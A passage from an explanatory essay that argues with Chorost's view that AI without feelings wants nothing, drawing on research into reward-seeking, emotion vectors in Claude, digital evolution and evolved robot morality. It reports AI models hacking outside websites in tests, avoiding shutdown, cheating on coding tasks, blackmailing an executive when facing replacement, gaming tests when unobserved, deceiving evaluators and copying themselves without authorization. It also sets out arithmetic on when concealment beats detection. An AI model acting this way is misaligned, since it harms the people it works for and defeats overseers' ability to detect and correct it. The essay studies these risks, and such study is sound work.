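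The type of training probably matters. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a framework for calculating which features of training make a trait more common. It also predicts that variety favours strategies that work across environments, if the amount of computing stays the same. Variety got the maze agent to pursue the cheese, but it may not fix a reward-seeker. A model that correctly guesses what its grader rewards will score as well as one that does what its developers intend, so the training algorithm has nothing to correct.

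Some of the AI companies' own tests came closer to Chorost's picture of a machine that meets resistance and devises counteractions. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026), a newsletter essay, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their best models hacked outside websites several times during internal cybersecurity tests. To do this, the models had to get past the sites' defences.

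Sam notes that some people see the episodes as a sign of slapdash security, others think the companies are losing control of their models, and cynics call the admissions publicity stunts. Poor security may well explain how a model reaches outside systems, but not why it attacks them. Researchers have also found that some models act to avoid being shut down in some artificial test scenarios.

### Doubts about ascribing wants

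A model's answer can change with the wording or order of the options, which weakens the case that it expresses a settled preference. Consistency across many questions is some evidence of settled preferences, although numbers that fit the answers on average can obscure how much individual answers vary. People's choices also depend on wording, so this variation raises doubts about how stable a model's preferences are more than about whether it has any.

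Role-play is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the company's model to a method actor playing an assistant named Claude. When the assistant schemes, the model may be continuing a story in which scheming fits the character. This may be the right explanation, but a model with access to real tools can do the same harm, such as hacking a website, whether or not it is playing a part.

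People also supply many of a model's goals in the prompt, its written instructions. The models that hacked outside websites were working on cybersecurity tasks that the companies had set them, and a model with no instructions may pursue nothing in particular. Højmark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of through the prompt. Even so, they treat reward-seeking as something a model does on certain kinds of task, so it need not be a fixed goal that the model has in every conversation.

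Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "I would prefer the first option" has not reported a preference. But their argument is about meaning, and a malicious program can do damage even if its outputs are meaningless.

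*What are large language models doing* (Frankish, 2024) asks whether chatbots talk for reasons, as people do when they answer a question because they want something. One way to find out is to see whether supposing that chatbots want things explains their behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers whether models only pass on what people have written, as a library does, or have their own beliefs and desires. It points to cases in which models make up new names for new things, which are difficult to explain if a model only transmits text. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. On this view, very simple creatures can have desires, and they don't have to be conscious.

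In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use a stricter test that requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think language models do well on representations but find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. None of these tests requires feeling, so passing them would not convince Chorost that an AI wants anything.

### Representations of emotion in Claude

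Chorost might reply that if trained systems do pursue goals, perhaps training has given them something like feelings. Research at Anthropic offers some support for this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing it, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

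The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the message changed.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

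A correlation could arise without the vectors having any influence, so the team also added vectors to the model's internal activations while it read about some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 raises the model's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 per cent.

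The vectors also affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly but could pass by cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and adding "calm" made it cheat less. Sometimes the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed composed. In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It used blackmail 22 per cent of the time, and "desperate" raised that rate while "calm" lowered it. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" also increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage.

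Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say that the patterns do not imply any experience. A model that learns to predict human writing needs to represent fear, because frightened people write and act differently from calm ones. The same vectors become active when the model reads about somebody else's fear or writes a frightened character, so their activity alone can't show that the model is afraid. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage and do not record a lasting mood. Adding a vector can change the model's behaviour, but a state could have that effect whether or not anything feels it.

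*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with what scientists know about emotion in animals and humans. Human emotions vary in their neural patterns, whereas Claude's representations are consistent and discrete. The vectors change what the model produces, but they do not reorganize its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. These differences are evidence against a close likeness to human emotion, but they do not rule out feeling in a very different kind of system.

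The research therefore gives some support to Chorost's link between wanting and feeling, since states resembling emotions shape Claude's preferences. It doesn't support his reassurance, because these states steer Claude's behaviour whether or not they are felt, and the one most like desperation makes Claude more likely to cheat and to blackmail. If they are felt, today's software has the feelings that Chorost thought it lacked.

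## Whether evolved machines would become moral

Claude's states resembling desperation and calm arose unplanned from training on human writing, whereas Chorost wanted engineers to produce feelings deliberately. In Slate, he proposed recreating the conditions in which he thinks animals acquired feelings. Machines would face a "lethally complex" environment that destroyed those that coped badly and rewarded those that coped well.

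### The sealed asteroid

The robots in this environment would have many sensors and manipulators to detect and respond to threats. They would build more of themselves, or order copies from a factory, and pass successful strategies on to their "children". Chorost models them on the roboticist Hans Moravec's "robot bush", a machine whose limbs branch repeatedly until they end in billions or trillions of manipulators small enough to handle molecules. Chorost imagines putting robot bushes in a hollowed-out asteroid, an idea from the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, where they would live in the soil and maintain a closed ecosystem microbe by microbe. Robots that did this well would multiply, and the rest would become raw material. If the asteroid were sealed and left for a long time, Chorost suggests, AI with sensations might eventually result.

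Chorost thinks electronics alone can't produce feelings, because computers have neither the watery chemistry of living cells nor surroundings complicated enough to require feelings. The asteroid is meant to supply those surroundings. Conn replied that a plane has none of a bird's biochemistry, yet flies higher, faster and farther than any bird, and that a collision harms the bird more than the plane. A superintelligence need not resemble a human any more than a plane resembles a bird. This comparison is a good reason to expect that machines can match human abilities without human materials. It doesn't show that electronics can feel, which Chorost doubts, but Conn also saw no reason why advanced AI should have sensations at all.

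Smith doubted that the asteroid would produce even intelligence. Every species on Earth has been under *selection pressure*, the features of an environment that determine which variants survive and are copied, but only one became as intelligent as humans. In an example Smith borrowed from the psychologist Steven Pinker, an elephant might think of the trunk as the pinnacle of evolution, but very few species have evolved one. Human intelligence may be a similar oddity. Smith expected the asteroid to produce something very good at surviving in the asteroid.

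Experiments in digital evolution, in which researchers copy programs with random changes and let the variants compete, give this worry some support. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from people who ran such experiments. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like wriggle, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over.

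In another experiment, simulated agents earned a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison, and the researchers changed which objects were edible in each generation so that the agents would have to learn. The most successful agents ignored most of their sensory input, because food and poison always alternated and an agent could score perfectly by eating every other object. Chorost thinks sensations evolved as a shortcut to knowing what is beneficial, but these agents had a simpler shortcut that involved hardly any sensing. The researchers fixed the problem by randomizing the order, and a richer world would contain fewer such patterns. Still, selection keeps whatever works, and that may include alternatives to feeling.

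### Kin and partners

Chorost says robots can have moral intuitions as soon as they can feel, beginning with "energy is good, no energy is bad". This is more an appetite than a moral intuition, and a machine covering the planet with solar panels could have it too. Reciprocity and an aversion to harming kin, which he expects later, are better examples of moral intuitions. He points out that dogs, dolphins and chimpanzees show something like morality, and that rats will save a drowning companion before they eat chocolate.

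Biologists have a standard condition for when helping relatives spreads, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the extra chance that the two share the gene for helping, compared with two random members of the population. Let c = 1 and b = 3.

| Recipient of a robot's help | r | r × b | Does helping spread? |
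|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the robot | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Equivalent of a full sibling | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Equivalent of a cousin | 0.125 | 0.375 | No |
| Human | 0 | 0 | No |

Robots would inherit designs instead of genes, but relatedness would affect selection in the same way. Robots copied from a single design would be as closely related as identical twins, so selection could make them very kind to one another, but it would give them no reason to be kind to humans.

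Reciprocity doesn't require relatedness. Suppose two machines meet repeatedly, that each can pay 1 to give the other 3, and that each stops helping a partner who fails to help. After every meeting, the probability that they meet again is w. A machine that always helps gains 2 per meeting, so its expected total is 2 / (1 − w). A machine that accepts help and gives none gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping pays better if

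2 / (1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3

Helping earns more than cheating when w > c/b, where w is the chance of meeting again, c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If c is 1 and b is 3, an even chance of meeting again means helping earns 4 and cheating earns 3. If the chance is one in five, helping earns only 2.5 and cheating still earns 3.

Humans could be partners of this kind, and Chorost is right that a machine that needs things from people has a reason to deal fairly with them. But for the machine, b is the value of human help. If b falls from 3 to 1.1, the chance of meeting again has to exceed 91 per cent for fair dealing to be worthwhile, and if b falls below 1, the machine always does better by cheating. Chorost also puts no humans on his asteroid, so the relatives and partners that the robots evolved to care about would be other robots.

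Researchers have watched cooperation evolve and break down in small two-wheeled robots with blue lights, some real and some simulated. The robots had to find food and avoid poison, which they could tell apart only from close by. Under conditions the researchers expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up when they reached the food, which showed the others where it was. In other runs, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors evolved to shine blue at the poison. Some competing robots lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see the light. Lehman and colleagues include the experiment as an example of unexpected behaviour. It supports Chorost's view that selection can produce cooperation nobody programmed, but the robots cooperated or deceived depending on which behaviour selection favoured.

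Smith warned that the asteroid might produce something with the morality of a shark, an animal that eats its own siblings in the womb. An embryo shares half its genes with a full sibling, so under Hamilton's rule, selection favors eating the sibling if the embryo gains more than half of what the sibling loses. Evolution therefore doesn't guarantee even an aversion to harming kin. In the comments below his post, Smith added that human ideas of goodness are tied to the instincts of a social species, and that evolved AIs without such instincts might behave like extremely intelligent reptiles. One reader suggested evolving them in a supportive environment, where helpful team players would thrive. That would probably make the robots more sociable, and might make them more sociable towards people if people were on the team.

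### Punishment and concealment

Chorost also relies on human punishment. Suppose a harmful act gains a machine 10, that humans detect such acts 10 per cent of the time, and that the penalty costs the machine 50. The expected value of the act is

10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5

The machine therefore gains on average from the act. It would still gain if humans confiscated the 10 whenever they caught it, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the machine keeps the 10 even when caught, humans would have to catch it more than 20 per cent of the time, or raise the penalty above 100, to make it lose on average.

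Better detection lowers the value of the act but also gives the machine a reason to hide it. At a detection rate of 30 per cent, the act is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and a machine that cares only about the total will not do it. But if the machine can give up 2 to conceal the act and bring the rate back down to 10 per cent, the act is worth 10 − 5 − 2 = 3.

Conn made this point without the numbers, arguing that any child knows you can stay out of trouble by not getting caught, and that punishing an AI might antagonize it or teach it to deceive. Conn added that people can't punish an act if they don't realize it is harmful, and that they might not understand an AI's actions because of their complexity. Fear of punishment therefore makes a machine cautious, but only while humans can detect what it does and punish it.

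Chorost has a better reply than this calculation suggests, because selection works on dispositions as well as decisions. Parents love their children without working out how closely related they are, and people who dislike hurting others don't reconsider whenever nobody is looking. If humans scrapped the robots that did harm in each generation, the survivors might have no inclination to do it.

Charles Ofria tried something similar with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the inputs in the test environment and stop replicating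 there.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the ordinary environment. The organisms evolved to perform only some of the time those tasks that sped up their replication. One that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, while the organisms were running, any that would have replicated faster than their ancestors.

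These organisms were far too simple to intend anything. Ofria removed the ones that replicated fast during the test, which left fast replicators that had appeared slow in it. Humans who scrapped misbehaving robots would likewise risk keeping those that misbehaved only when unobserved, unless they could observe the robots everywhere. A robot able to reason about its overseers could also conceal more than Ofria's organisms did.

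### The escalator of reason

Chorost's account of moral progress is supposed to explain how the robots' concern would extend beyond kin and useful partners. It rests on Singer's escalator, which Pinker took up in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In Chorost's version, a member of a small tribe tells another that he can have more nuts. She asks why, and "Because" will not satisfy her, so he has to offer a reason she could accept, perhaps that he gathered them. That reason applies to anyone who gathers nuts, so when she gathers more the next day, he has to let her keep them or find a better argument. People who start giving reasons to get their own way can end up committed to principles that restrain them.

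As evidence, Chorost cites Pinker's finding that violence has declined over the long run, even counting the Second World War and the Holocaust. He also quotes John Smart, who expects AIs to be "vastly more responsible, regulated, and self-restrained than human beings".

Reasoning can widen a machine's concern to include humans, but only if it starts from a premise that can apply to them. A machine that thought pain was bad, and realized that humans feel pain, would have to explain why human pain didn't count. A machine that began with "energy is good", or with concern for its own copies, could reason with perfect consistency and never come to care about humans. In reply to a reader, Smith noted that intelligence can make people more moral or more immoral, because it also helps them pursue selfish interests and disguise what they are doing, sometimes from themselves.

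The escalator also works only if people can refuse a bad reason. Chorost says that bad reasons eventually cause a revolt or a social collapse, which assumes that those who get less are strong enough to revolt. Animals are not, and Singer is best known for arguing that humans still treat them appallingly after thousands of years of moral reasoning. Humans might be similarly powerless against a superintelligence. Conn granted, for the sake of argument, that machines would become gentler as humans have, but asked how people would survive the violent early stages, a question Chorost does not answer.

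### Wild and domesticated AI

Biologists and philosophers have recently returned to the question, now that AI systems write code and help design their successors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what to select for and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects and human control erodes. They report that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Chorost's asteroid is an ecosystem in this sense, because the robots that multiply are those that survive in the soil.

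The philosopher Maarten Boudry is much less worried about current AI. He and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. An article for Human Progress explains that domestication means controlling reproduction, and that dogs are mostly safe because breeders ruthlessly select against aggression. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry adds that a deceptive chatbot has no stake in its deception, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

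Boudry's view is close to Chorost's view that today's software wants nothing, except that Boudry ties real goals to natural selection instead of feeling. But he reaches the opposite conclusion about evolving AI, because he thinks natural selection in the wild could give machines selfish drives. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Chorost could reply that his asteroid is sealed, but he intends its inhabitants to join the human economy eventually, so sealing them in only postpones the problem.

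Breeding would suit Chorost's purpose better. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, allowing only the tamest to reproduce. Within ten generations, some wagged their tails and sought out human company. The foxes seem to enjoy being with people, so breeding can apparently produce a liking for people as well as good behaviour. However, a capable AI might understand how it is being selected, whereas a fox cub doesn't know that approaching a hand will give it a chance to breed.

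In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that the inner workings may be opaque, though he replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But dog breeders could tolerate mistakes, because one bad dog cannot do much damage. Müller and colleagues also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. This copying could allow evolution outside human control to begin, though it was not itself evolution.

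Whether evolved machines become moral also depends on what their breeders reward. Nesse (2015) observes in *Will Thinking Machines Evolve To Be As Wonderful As Dogs?* that human desires shape thinking machines, and that people failed to foresee how email and social media would take over their lives. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own descendants while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If deceiving the evaluators helps an AI reproduce, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, an AI with 8 points for real usefulness and 3 for deception would score 11 and beat an honest AI with 10.

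Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. But nobody has such a test for kindness, and programs can exploit well-defined tests too. When researchers used digital evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, one solution always returned an empty list, which passed because the test did not count it as out of order.

Moral progress would also depend on the machines continuing to change. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, although the system around it has to run and train the offspring, much as a cell supplies the machinery for a virus. Some lineages may begin to copy themselves perfectly and so stop evolving. If Chorost's robots did this, their inherited morality would stop developing, and any further improvement would have to come from learning or argument.

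### Building machines that feel

Engineers might produce feeling without an evolutionary struggle. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, whose work with brain-damaged patients supports a link between feeling and good decisions, proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They would build robots from soft materials that can suffer damage, fill them with sensors, and have them keep their internal conditions within the limits they need to function, as living things do with temperature and blood sugar. The robot's equivalent of a feeling would register how well this was going, which would give the robot a reason to care about what it did.

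In Michigan Public's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026), the writer Michael Pollan also links feeling to vulnerability and having a body that can be hurt. He doubts computers will ever be conscious, but in *A World Appears* (2026) he describes researchers who think machines with feelings would be kinder than machines without them.

Man and Damasio's robot would value its survival for its own sake, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker values survival only as a means to making paperclips. As a safeguard, Man and Damasio propose empathy, a fixed link between the robot's feelings and those of others. This would change the punishment calculation. If hurting somebody caused the machine distress worth 20, a harmful act that gained it 10 would leave it 10 worse off even if no one found out. Empathy would then do what Chorost wants from a moral sense, without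 depending on humans having power over the machine.

But a machine could have feelings without empathy. Plenty of people with strong feelings are cruel. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* wants affection at first and turns to murder after people reject it. A robot that could suffer might resent those who made it suffer. Engineers would have to make its empathy stronger than its resentment and stop it from removing that empathy.

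Evolving robots until they can feel, as Chorost proposes, would cause a great deal of suffering if it worked. Once some of the robots could feel, their environment would be killing creatures capable of pain and fear, and it would have to keep doing so for many generations before any of them developed a moral sense.
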